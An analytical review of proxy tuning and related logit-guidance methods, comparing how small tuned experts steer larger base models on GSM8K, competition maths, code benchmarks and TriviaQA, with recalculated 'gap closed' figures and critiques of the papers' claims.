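The guided 13B model closes a larger share of its gap than the guided 70B model does, but the 13B model's expert alone would have closed 77%. The guided 13B model scores 3.3 points higher than the expert, a gain that could be chance. At 70B, the expert alone would have closed only 53% of the gap, and the guided model's 13.3-point gain over it is far too large to be chance. That gain is about half the difference between the expert's score and the directly tuned model's. With the chat expert, which scored 23.0% alone, the guided 70B model gained only nine points over the expert.

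More than 99.7% of the guided responses, at both sizes, gave the final answer after the four hash symbols. A base model would almost never write these symbols unprompted, so the format clearly came from the small expert. The guided 70B model still got 46% of the 1,319 problems wrong. At most about four of its responses lacked the symbols, so nearly all of its errors must be wrong numbers given in the correct format.

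The expert and the directly tuned model learned the same format from the same data, so format can't explain much of the differences among 40.6%, 53.9% and 67.9%. The larger base model improved the reasoning or the arithmetic, and direct tuning improved one or both further. The rise from 9.6% is harder to interpret because an unknown part of it comes from the base model's failure to give a clear answer.

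The guided 13B model's solution to the duck problem shows that a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. The model correctly subtracted three eggs from 16, but then multiplied the four eggs for baking by seven, as if the question covered a week, and calculated 13 − 28 as 15. Its response had all the brackets and hash symbols in place and ended with "#### 30". With the chat expert, the same base model solved this problem correctly, although it solved far fewer problems overall (26.4%, against 43.9% with the specialist).

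Anyone who has the large model's weights could instead use LoRA, which needs fewer resources than full tuning because it trains only a small set of added parameters. On GSM8K, LoRA scored 32.4% at 13B, well below proxy tuning, and 63.0% at 70B, well above it. Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works poorly when the training solutions look very different from the base model's usual text. Poor training settings may also explain the 13B result, since the fully tuned 7B model scored higher. On the same four processors, training took about two and a half hours for the 7B expert and 39 hours for LoRA on the 70B model.

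### Left and right of the equals sign

Liu and colleagues also examined which parts of a solution change most under guidance, using Llama-2-13b with the chat expert rather than the GSM8K specialist. At each step, they measured how much guidance had raised the probability of the token that the guided model chose. They then compared these increases for tokens on the left and right sides of each equation. In "16 − 3 = 13", the left side expresses a decision about what to calculate, and the right side is the result.

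Proxy tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations and 0.056 on the right side. Liu and colleagues conclude that it contributes more to working out reasoning steps than to producing facts.

The numbers fit that conclusion, but part of the difference probably has a simpler cause. Once a model has written "16 − 3 =", only one number is correct, and the base model may already give it a high probability. If "13" has a probability of 0.95, guidance can add at most 0.05. There is more room for change to the left of the equals sign, where several first steps may be reasonable. Some of that change could be stylistic. A solution can subtract three eggs and then four, or add them first, and it can write multiplication as "×" or "*". Switching between these would count towards the 0.131 without making the answer more likely to be right.

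The averages also combine correct and incorrect equations. This guided model got only about a quarter of the problems right, so most of its solutions contained an error, and guidance may have promoted some of the wrong steps. The analysis shows that the small models have more influence on which calculations the large model sets up than on the results it writes down, but not that this influence improves the choice of calculations. A more direct test would apply the offset only to the left sides of equations, then only to the right sides, and compare the scores.

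### Long solutions from a small expert

GSM8K solutions are usually a few lines long. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens, trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails. Zhang and colleagues' ThinkLogit method is meant to transfer this behaviour from a small model to a large one.

The setup is proxy tuning with α left at 1, using Qwen2.5-32B as the large base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the expert, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the anti-expert. DeepSeek made the expert by tuning the anti-expert on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1.

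The scores below are averages over eight attempts per problem. AIME and AMC are American school maths competitions, and AIME is harder. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions at PhD level, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The two comparison models each have 32 billion parameters and were trained directly on long reasoning, s1.1 with 1,000 examples and R1-Distill with 800,000. "Gap closed" is for plain ThinkLogit, measured against R1-Distill-32B, whose training most resembles the expert's.

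| Benchmark | 1.5B expert | 32B base | ThinkLogit | Preference-trained variant | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 25.4 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH Level 5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 38% |
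| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 21% |

ThinkLogit beat both the expert and the base model on all six benchmarks. On average, it closed 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-32B and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B. These figures are far below the 76% for the GSM8K specialist, but the gains here are less likely to come from better formatting. Qwen2.5-32B scored 57.2% on AMC 2023 without guidance, so the grader must have been able to parse most of its answers.

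The guided model's gain over the expert varies widely. It is 17.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 12.9 on GPQA Diamond, where the large base model was already well ahead of the expert. On AIME 2025, the small expert scored more than twice as high as the base model, and the guided model got only one more correct answer than the expert in 240 attempts, so the expert alone would have been enough for those problems.

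Zhang and colleagues limited every response to 8,192 tokens. Guided responses to AIME 2025 problems averaged about 6,000 tokens, so some probably reached the limit before giving an answer. The limit may have lowered the directly trained models' scores too, in which case the real gap could be wider than the one in the table.

In the July version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported relative gains over the base model of 26% for ThinkLogit and 29% for the preference-trained variant. The October version reports 21.5% (a rise in the average score from 35.0% to 42.5%) and 24.2%. The AIME and AMC scores are the same in both versions, but the later one adds science and code, where the gains are smaller, and uses a different selection of MATH problems. On the four maths benchmarks alone, the October scores give gains of 28% and 33%.

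### The warm-up and the strength of guidance

In the July version, guidance starts only after the large base model has written the first 100 tokens by itself. Zhang and colleagues added this warm-up because guidance from the first token made many responses repetitive. Without it, the score fell from 19.2% to 17.9% on AIME 2025 and from 62.2% to 50.9% on AMC 2023, which is below the base model's score. The October version gives the formula without a warm-up, but its unchanged AIME and AMC scores suggest that those results still relied on one.

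The warm-up is the opposite of what one might expect from the Llama 2 experiments, where the large model needed help to begin an answer and guidance changed the earliest tokens most often. Qwen2.5-32B seems able to begin a solution unaided, and the expert's tendency to reason at length may do more harm than good before there is any reasoning to check.

The strength of guidance, α, mattered even more. At α = 0.5, the scores were 5.8% on AIME 2025 and 36.6% on AMC 2023, both below the unguided model's. At α = 1.5, they were 13.3% and 41.9%. A user who chose the wrong value could easily end up with a worse model, but the default of 1 worked well for every pair of models in the main experiments, so it may not need adjusting each time.

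### Longer responses or better reasoning?

Guidance made responses about five times longer, from an average of 835 tokens to 4,343 on AMC 2023. To test whether length alone caused the gains, Zhang and colleagues used budget forcing, which replaces the end of a response with "Wait" to keep the model writing. This produced about 8,000 tokens per problem and lowered the scores to 7.1% on AIME 2025 and 49.1% on AMC 2023. The model often kept restating the same conclusion. Putting one example of a long solution in the prompt also made responses longer and less accurate.

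Words associated with trying alternatives, backtracking and checking also became much more common with guidance. This is weaker evidence, because the words counted include everyday ones such as "but", "again" and "test", and because a model could pick up the vocabulary of careful reasoning without reasoning any better.

In one example, the guided model solved a problem that both the expert and the base model got wrong alone. The problem was about a cubic polynomial and the correct answer was 15, but the expert answered 100 and the base model 55. The guided model started to write a computer program, abandoned that approach as unworkable, switched to algebra, rechecked a suspicious fraction and reached 15.

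Another control makes the benefit look narrower. In the July version, Zhang and colleagues tuned the 32B model on 10,000 of the small expert's correct solutions. They conclude that this failed to improve accuracy. The AIME 2025 score did stay at 8.3%, but the AMC 2023 score rose from 57.2% to 61.6%, almost as high as ThinkLogit's 62.2%, with responses a quarter as long. Most of the benefit on AMC 2023, the easier competition, doesn't seem to require long reasoning.

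The longer responses are also the main drawback. Guidance slowed the 32B model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second when the three models ran in turn. With the extra length, a typical AMC answer takes roughly seven times as long as one from the base model. Running the models in parallel could remove most of the slowdown per token, but it wouldn't shorten the responses. A directly trained reasoning model would also produce long responses.

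With a larger, 7-billion-parameter expert, the guided model scored much higher, reaching 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC 2023. Zhang and colleagues don't give that expert's own scores alongside these, so it is unclear whether the 32B model added anything. The 1.5B expert also improved large models from three other families on MATH-500, with the biggest gain, 25.9 points, for LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B. These models had already learned to follow instructions, so it is less likely that they simply failed to answer before guidance.

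### Training the expert to complement the large model

The preference-trained variant is meant to correct a mismatch between the two models. An expert trained in isolation gets no information about which problems the large model can already solve, so its offset may introduce errors into a solution that was correct so far. Zhang and colleagues had both models attempt problems from the MATH training set five times each, then collected pairs in which one model was right and the other wrong.

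In some pairs, the large model's short, correct solution is preferred over the expert's long, incorrect one, which trains the expert to leave the large model's good answers alone. In the others, the expert's long, correct solution is preferred over the large model's short, incorrect one, which trains the expert to intervene more confidently. The researchers trained only the small model, using 10,000 pairs and direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

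The average score rose from 42.5% to 43.5%. The clearest gain was 3.2 points on MATH Level 5, while the LiveCodeBench score fell by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the training pairs, which were all maths problems.

They also tried other ways of training the expert and tested each on AMC 2023:

| Further training of the expert | Guided score |
|---|---|
| None (plain ThinkLogit) | 62.2 |
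| Both kinds of pair | 63.7 |
| Correct and incorrect solutions from the expert only | 58.8 |
| Only pairs where the expert was right | 57.2 |
| Only pairs where the large model was right | 51.9 |
| Imitating correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9 |
| Imitating the expert's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitating the large model's correct solutions | 44.7 |

These results show that further training can easily make an expert worse. Every alternative to the full mixture of pairs did worse than no further training at all. Imitating the large model's short solutions did the most damage, probably because it removed the long reasoning that the offset was supposed to transfer. The results are weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the mixture is necessary, because the full mixture beat plain ThinkLogit by only 1.5 points, or five correct answers in 320 attempts.

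### Experts trained by reinforcement learning

The experts discussed so far learned by imitating written solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that end in the right answer. Many researchers think this mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, the changes it makes to a small model should transfer well to a large one, which would already have the knowledge and need only the habits.

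In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5 models. They used the proxy-tuning formula with an expert that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on maths. Because they also had a 32B model with the same training, their results can be used to calculate both the gap closed and the gain over the expert. The table shows results for the 32B base model guided by a 14B expert. Scores for the expert, the guided model and the directly trained model are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

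| Benchmark | 32B base | 14B expert | Guided 32B | Directly trained 32B | Gap closed | Gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 85% | +0.7 |
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 95% | +2.5 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 105% | +2.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 88% | +0.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 74% | +6.5 |
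| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 62% | +3.9 |

On average, guidance closed 85% of the gap, but the expert alone would have closed about 65%. GSM8K has also become too easy to be informative. A base model stronger than Llama 2 already scores 93.1%, and the whole gap left to close is 2.6 points.

Smaller experts helped less. A 7B expert closed 63% of the gap on average, and a 1.5B expert closed about 27%, calculated from the published scores. (The paper lists 84.1% for the 1.5B expert on Minerva, but its own scores give 32.5%.) Ouyang and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to a mismatch between the training and testing prompts.

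The share of the gap closed on AIME 2024 also depends on which baseline score is used. Ouyang and colleagues scored each base model on a single greedy attempt, and the 3.3% they report is one problem out of 30. Zhang and colleagues averaged eight attempts with a different set-up and got 14.6% from the same base model on the same problems. With that baseline, the gap closed would be about 28% instead of 62%, though the gain over the expert wouldn't change.

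Ouyang and colleagues tested how much reinforcement learning alters a model by feeding 50 solutions written by the directly trained 32B model to the 32B base model, one token at a time. The base model's top choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time. Many of the mismatches were at words that start a check or a change of approach. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning changes only a few important decisions.

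The directly trained model's solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 659 tokens, so even a small share of mismatched tokens means the base model would have chosen differently at about 30 points in a typical solution. The base model was also given the trained model's text up to each point, which is much easier than having to write that text itself. Guidance raised the share of matching tokens only to 96.4%, although it closed 95% of the gap in MATH500 scores. The guided model evidently reaches correct answers without exactly reproducing the trained model's solutions.

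These experts changed solution length much less than ThinkLogit's expert did. Guided responses to MATH500 averaged 592 tokens, compared with 567 for the base model. Results also depended less on guidance strength, with reasonably good MATH500 scores for α from 0.3 to 1.5. A plausible reason is that an expert trained by reinforcement learning stays close to its own base model, so its offsets are smaller and errors in scaling them matter less.

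Guidance also helped Llama-3.1-70B, whose GSM8K score rose from 56.1% to 82.2% with an 8B expert. Its MATH500 score rose by 6.9 points, and its scores on four other benchmarks rose by one to five points. Ouyang and colleagues note that the expert had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, which may explain why those two scores rose most. They don't report scores for the expert alone or for a directly trained 70B model, so the results show improvement over the base model but not how much the larger model contributed.

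ThinkLogit also works with experts trained on only one or two problems, though the gains are small. One such expert raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 2.9 points on each AIME set, or seven more correct answers out of 240. In the July version of the paper, it left the AMC 2023 score unchanged at 57.2%. Zhang and colleagues also used another small expert to guide R1-Distill-32B, which could already reason at length. Its scores rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on one AIME set and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the other.

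### Maths problems with images, and some failures

*ProxyThinker* applied the same idea to problems with diagrams. Its large models had already learned to follow instructions, so formatting should account for little of the gains. Guidance from one 7B expert raised a 72B model's score from 74.8% to 78.1% on MathVista and from 55.1% to 58.6% on MathVerse, closing 60% and 53% of the gap to a directly trained model. It closed only 24% of the gap on MathVision.

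A different expert raised a 32B model's MathVision score from 38.4% to 40.8% but lowered the 72B model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%. The paper therefore overstates its results in claiming consistent improvement on every benchmark except MMMU, a knowledge-heavy test on which no expert made a clear difference.

An expert's own score is also a poor predictor of how well it will steer another model. In a test of spatial questions about images, a 2B expert trained by imitation scored 61.0% and one trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.4%. Guidance from the first changed a 7B model's score from 62.7% to 62.5%, while guidance from the second raised it to 66.3%. ThinkLogit's main expert also learned by imitation but guided well, possibly because it learned from long worked solutions.

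Zhang and colleagues describe three ways guided long reasoning goes wrong. In a geometry problem, the large model set up the right equations but missed the insight needed to finish, then repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens of output and guessed. In a problem about a game with tokens, it correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, then listed 21 among the losing positions. The error hid the simple pattern in the list, so the model went back to checking positions one by one.

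The third problem asks for six digits in a two-by-three grid, with the three two-digit columns adding up to 99. The top digits must add up to 8 and the bottom digits to 19, because the units carry over, but the guided model assumed that both sums were 9. When this led to 18 = 9, its output noted the contradiction, but it reread the question instead of revising the assumption, and continued until it ran out of space. The small expert had transferred the checking behaviour, but neither model supplied the idea of carrying, which was needed to correct the error.

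Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering α when a response starts to repeat itself, so that the large model can break out of the loop or stop. They tried a constant α of 0.5 on two competitions, and it did worse than no guidance on both, so lowering α during repetition would have to work better than that.

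## Code that must pass tests

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, code was the only category where the guided model usually scored below its own small expert. Guidance still improved every base model's score, by up to 32 points.

### What the tests check

The first benchmark, CodexEval, is OpenAI's HumanEval under another name. Each of its 164 problems gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. In one problem, the function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model writes the rest of the function, and the grader runs it on test cases. The second benchmark, DS-1000, has 1,000 Python problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Liu and colleagues used a sample of 200.

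Style can't raise these scores directly. A function passes if it returns the right answers, whatever algorithm or variable names it uses. Format still matters, because the whole response has to run as Python. The code must be complete and correctly indented, and any stray text, such as a friendly introduction, would make it fail.

CodexEval's format is fairly easy for a base model to follow. The prompt is the start of a program, so the model only has to continue the text, as it learned to do in pretraining. Generation stops when the model starts something new after the function, such as a second function, so rambling hurts scores less than on GSM. Liu and colleagues also blocked "pass" and "...", which programmers use to leave a function empty, and deleted lines that began with "print" or "assert".

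Llama-2-70b starts from 62.0% on CodexEval but only 9.6% on GSM, probably in part because it fails to give a clear answer to some GSM problems. Its CodexEval score is a better guide to what it can do. DS-1000 leaves more room for formatting errors than CodexEval, because generation stops only when the model writes an end marker or reaches the length limit.

A program can pass a small set of tests and still have a bug. HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval, has about 80 times as many test inputs.

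### Ten attempts at each problem

Liu and colleagues sampled 20 programs per problem and reported pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. If c of the 20 programs pass, the estimate for that problem is

pass@10 = 1 − C(20 − c, 10) / C(20, 10)

C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten programs from n, so the fraction is the probability that ten programs chosen at random include no working one. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. One working program out of 20 gives a pass@10 of 50%, although a single attempt succeeds only 5% of the time. Two working programs give 76%, and five give 98%.

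A model can score well on pass@10 by solving each problem only occasionally, so the score is a poor measure of reliability. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@10. A second model that writes two working programs out of 20 for every problem scores 10% on pass@1 but 76% on pass@10.

Variety among the samples also helps, and it depends partly on temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Lower temperatures make the samples more alike. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), which studies training on compressed text and is unrelated to proxy tuning, also computes pass@10 from 20 samples but uses 0.2, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

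### A code specialist as the expert

The expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on general code and Python. The anti-expert was the original Llama 2 7B. The directly tuned models were the larger versions of CodeLlama-Python. All scores are pass@10.

| Benchmark | Large model | Base | 7B expert | Guided | Directly tuned | Gap closed | Gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
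| CodexEval | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | −3.2 |
| CodexEval | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% | −10.8 |
| DS-1000 | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −3.0 |

The guided model closed 71% of the gap on CodexEval, but the expert alone would have closed 78%. On DS-1000 at 13B, the guided model closed 54% and the expert would have closed 89%. The guided model beat the expert only at 70B on CodexEval, by the equivalent of about three problems.

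With so few problems, each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the three smaller differences from the expert could be chance, but the 10.8-point deficit is probably real. The results therefore don't establish that guidance generally makes a code expert worse. Still, using a larger base model brought no clear benefit in any of the four cases, even though it meant running 27 or 84 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

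### Why a larger base model added so little

If Liu and colleagues are right that more general pretraining doesn't help a specialist model, the larger base model's correction adds nothing useful to the code expert.

The correction could even do harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has to combine two tables, the right command is "merge", and "join" is a plausible mistake that can make the whole program fail. The expert's logits are 3.0 for "merge" and 2.0 for "join", which gives "merge" a probability of 73%. The small base model's logits are 1.0 and 1.5, and the large base model's are 1.5 and 3.0. The correction adds the difference between the large and small base models to the expert's logits, which is 0.5 for "merge" and 1.5 for "join". Both commands now have a logit of 3.5, so the probability of "merge" falls to 50%.

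However, the hypothesis as stated is too broad. The directly tuned models improve with size, from 68.9% to 78.6% to 89.2% on CodexEval and from 53.6% to 56.9% to 67.6% on DS-1000, so a larger pretrained model makes a better code specialist if it gets the code training itself. The untuned models also improve greatly between 13B and 70B, so larger-scale general pretraining teaches some coding. But adding that ability to a small specialist through the difference between two base models didn't work.

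Specialisation can't be the whole explanation either, because the expert trained on GSM8K was also a specialist and the guided 70B model beat it by 13.3 points. The amount of training may matter more. The maths expert went through 7,473 problems twice, whereas CodeLlama had a further stage of pretraining. After brief tuning, a small model still has many weaknesses that a larger one can make up for. Long training on code fixes many of them, so the larger model often corrects for mistakes the expert no longer makes. Nudging had similar trouble with the extensively trained Llama 3 models.

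Pass@10 could also miss a benefit. If the larger model's correction makes the guided model more confident, its samples will be more alike, and pass@10 could fall even while pass@1 rises. Liu and colleagues don't report pass@1.

Results on maths count against loss of variety as the explanation. Ouyang and colleagues found that their guided 32B model matched or beat the directly trained model on pass@k across six maths benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, the guided model did better with four attempts than the unguided model did with 16. Guidance could still reduce variety on code, which neither result covers.

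A more direct test would multiply the larger model's correction by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives the expert alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary proxy tuning. If some weight in between clearly beat the expert, the correction would be useful, but proxy tuning would be adding too much of it. If no weight did, the hypothesis would look stronger. Adjusting α can't test this, because lowering it moves the guided model towards the large base model instead of the expert.

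### Newer models and single attempts

Few later studies have tested logit guidance on code. Two of them used Qwen2.5 models, measured success on single attempts, and got better results than the CodeLlama experiment.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 problems from LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems from programming contests. Their guided 32B model beat both its base model and its 1.5B expert. It closed 60% of the gap to s1.1-32B but only 21% of the gap to R1-Distill-32B.

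Unlike the CodeLlama pair, these two small models specialised in maths. The difference between a large general model and a small maths model probably reflects a good deal of coding knowledge as well as size. The expert seems to have affected how the large model reasoned, since words associated with checking and backtracking became more common on code, as they did on maths.

Ouyang and colleagues' experiment is closer to the CodeLlama one because the expert was trained specifically on code, using reinforcement learning with rewards for programs that passed tests. They used this 7B expert to guide Qwen-2.5-14B-1M and took one greedy attempt at each problem. The score rose from 82.3% to 85.4% on HumanEval+, from 69.6% to 76.5% on MBPP+ (378 short Python problems) and from 34.3% to 37.6% on LiveCodeBench. They give no scores for a directly trained 14B model, so the gap closed can't be calculated.

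That comparison also omits the expert's own scores, but *Code-R1* (GitHub user ganler, 2025) lists results for two versions of the expert, one trained on 2,000 problems and the other on 12,000. The guided model scored higher than both on all three benchmarks. It beat the 2,000-problem version by 0.6 points on HumanEval+, 6.4 on MBPP+ and 9.0 on LiveCodeBench, and the 12,000-problem version by 1.9, 2.2 and 7.9 points. The HumanEval+ lead amounts to only one to three problems, and the two projects may have run the tests differently.

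The 14B baseline's scores of 82.3% and 69.6% are also odd, because they are identical to those ganler lists for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the same two benchmarks. This may be a coincidence, but if someone copied the wrong row, the reported gains over the 14B model on those benchmarks would be wrong, though the leads over the expert would not change.

*LogitsCoder* (2026) reports that contrastive decoding, one of its comparison methods, raised pass@1 on introductory problems in the APPS benchmark from 18% to 35%. Contrastive decoding doesn't involve a tuned expert, so this result doesn't show whether a larger base model would improve a code specialist.

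The newer results are consistent with the older ones if we compare how well the base model and the expert wrote code before guidance. The table shows each difference in percentage points, using the version of the Qwen expert trained on 12,000 problems.

| Benchmark and large model | Base minus expert | Guided minus expert |
|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, Llama 2 13B | −35.2 | −3.2 |
| DS-1000, Llama 2 13B | −27.4 | −10.8 |
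| DS-1000, Llama 2 70B | −9.7 | −3.0 |
| CodexEval, Llama 2 70B | −6.9 | +1.8 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5 14B | −4.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5 14B | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5 14B | +4.6 | +7.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5 32B | +12.1 | +17.9 |

Guidance beat the expert by the most where the large base model was already the better coder, and did worse than the expert where the base model was far behind. Some of this pattern is automatic because both columns subtract the same expert score. The rows also mix pass@10 with single attempts. The maths specialist is an exception, since the guided 70B model easily beat it despite the base model's very low GSM score, but formatting problems had lowered that score. For code, it makes sense to test the base model and the expert separately before combining them. If the expert is far ahead, it is probably better to use it alone.

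## Questions that test factual knowledge

Answering a trivia question depends mostly on whether a model has learned the fact, whereas a model can often work out the answer to a maths or coding problem. Guidance can raise the score on trivia questions in several ways. The large base model may have already learned the answer and only need guidance to produce it. The small expert may have learned the answer during tuning, and the offset may transfer it to the large model. Guidance may also add no knowledge and only change the answers to a form that the grader accepts.

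### Trivia with a specialist expert

For TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models of all three sizes on 87,622 questions with short answers, then tested them on 11,313 other questions. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model served as the expert. They scored all answers by exact match.

| Large model | Base | 7B expert | Guided | Directly tuned | Gap closed | Gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
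| 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | +0.1 |
| 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | +6.9 |

The guided 13B model closed 84% of its gap, but the expert alone would have closed as much. The guided model's lead over the expert was about 11 questions, well within the margin of error of roughly 0.9 points. At 70B, the expert alone would have closed 59% of the gap, and the guided model answered about 780 more questions correctly than the expert. Both guided models got the same answer format from the same small expert, so most of that gain probably comes from facts the 70B model learned in pretraining.

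The 98% figure is relative to full tuning, which set a low target. Liu and colleagues also tuned the large models with LoRA, which scored 66.0% at 13B and 75.3% at 70B, well above full tuning at both sizes. Measured against LoRA, the guided 70B model closed only 58% of the gap. However, training the 70B model with LoRA took 459 hours, while training the small expert took 30 hours on the same four processors.

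Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works well here because TriviaQA answers resemble the base model's usual text, so tuning has little to change. That explains why LoRA could match full tuning, but not why it would outperform it by 12 points. Full tuning may have made the models lose some facts or fit the training questions too closely.

If full tuning did damage the 70B model's recall, and guidance preserves knowledge better, as Liu and colleagues proposed for TruthfulQA, the guided model should have outscored the fully tuned one. It only matched it, even though its own weights never changed, and scored 12.6 points below the LoRA-tuned model. This may be partly because the small expert was also fully tuned, so its offset could carry over some of the same damage. Guiding the 70B model with a LoRA-tuned expert would test this.

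### The same facts in different forms

Exact-match scoring can undercount what a model knows. Liu and colleagues give the example of the question "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks?", which Llama-2-13b answered with "Ross Bagdasarian Sr." without guidance and "Ross Bagdasarian" with it. Both answers name the same man, but each is marked correct only if it matches an accepted alias.

Fan, Lu and colleagues, in *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024), provide scores that show how large this effect can be. They tested several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TriviaQA without worked examples in the prompt:

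| Further training of the 7B model | TriviaQA exact match |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA questions | 52.1 |
| None (base model) | 36.7 |
| Maths problems | 20.4 |
| News summaries | 0.2 |
| General chat (Llama 2 chat) | 0.2 |

The chat version probably scored poorly because it answered in full sentences, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong even when they contain the right name. The version trained on summaries probably had a similar problem. Chat training is unlikely to have erased nearly every fact in the model, since all five versions share the same pretraining and the chat version is a capable assistant.

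The untuned models' scores also measure knowledge poorly. In the same tests, the 13B base model scored 36.5%, slightly below the 7B base model, though it almost certainly knows more trivia. So when guidance raises a base model's score from the thirties or forties into the fifties, much of the gain may come from shorter, cleaner answers.

Fan and colleagues also guided the 13B base model with four experts whose behaviour conflicted: the TriviaQA specialist, the chat model, and the specialists in maths and summaries. The weight given to each expert changed at every token. The TriviaQA score fell to 22.5%, below both the unguided model's 36.5% and the TriviaQA specialist's 52.1%. The other experts seem to have made the model less likely to give short answers.

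According to the paper's abstract, this combination closes the performance gap by 86.3%. That number matches the guided model's average score (39.42) divided by the directly tuned model's (45.68). But the untuned 13B model already averaged 37.93, so guidance closed only 19% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models.

### When the larger base model adds facts

The guided model's gain over the expert is a better measure of the larger model's factual contribution, because the expert already answers in the right form. This gain comes from the scale correction, which resembles contrastive decoding. The scores therefore also show how much the contrast between two base models helps with recalling facts when it is added to a tuned model's logits.

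| Source | Small pair | Large base | Expert alone | Guided | Gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1.1B | 13B | 33.7 | 48.7 | +15.1 |
| Fan and colleagues | 7B | 13B | 52.1 | 52.8 | +0.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 13B | 55.8 | 55.9 | +0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 70B | 55.8 | 62.7 | +6.9 |

The contrast raises scores a lot when the two base models differ greatly in size, but adds almost nothing between 7B and 13B. In both studies, the directly tuned 13B model scored about four points higher than the 7B expert, so a lack of additional knowledge in the 13B model doesn't fully explain the small gain from the contrast.

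The 1.1B pair gives the clearest evidence that guidance can combine the expert's training in how to answer with the base model's factual knowledge. The expert alone scored 33.7% and the 13B base model alone scored 36.4%, but together they reached 48.7%. The base model contained more factual knowledge than the expert but often failed to give an acceptable answer, which the expert had learned to do.

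None of these experiments tests contrastive decoding alone, without the tuned model. In that setting, subtracting one base model's scores from the other's could easily hurt recall, because the difference may be close to zero when both models give a fact a high probability, as it was for the second half of "unicorn".

### Passing on facts that the large model never learned

TriviaQA mostly tests whether guidance can bring out knowledge the model already has. Liu and colleagues ran one experiment on new knowledge, using GPT-3.5, whose training data reportedly stopped in September 2021. The questions came from RealtimeQA, a regularly updated set of multiple-choice questions from news sites, and covered June 2022 to December 2023.

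To make the expert, the researchers searched Google for each test question, retrieved ten articles and continued pretraining the small Llama model on them. They then used the difference between this model and the original to adjust GPT-3.5's probabilities for A, B, C and D.

| Model | RealtimeQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model before training on the articles | 28.4 |
| Small expert | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 |
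| GPT-3.5 with guidance | 56.5 |

The 2.3-point rise is about 80 more correct answers, and Liu and colleagues found it statistically significant. Learning the answer format can't explain much of the rise, since every answer was a single letter and news articles don't teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions. Both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5, so the difference between their predictions evidently contained information that GPT-3.5 lacked.

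However, the expert had an unrealistic advantage because it trained on articles retrieved for the test questions. A search for a news question might even return a page with the question and its answer. Liu and colleagues call it an "oracle" expert and say that a realistic version would use general web data from after 2021, which they avoided because of the computation required. General data would contain far fewer of the tested facts.

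Even with this help, the expert answered only 37.2% of the questions correctly, and its 8.8-point improvement shrank to 2.3 points in GPT-3.5. Part of the loss follows from the arithmetic. If GPT-3.5 gives an outdated answer twice the probability of the correct one, the offset has to favour the correct answer by more than about 0.7 to change the choice. If the outdated answer is 20 times as probable, the offset has to exceed 3.0. A weakly learned fact can therefore change the choice when the two probabilities are close, but not when the outdated answer is much more probable.

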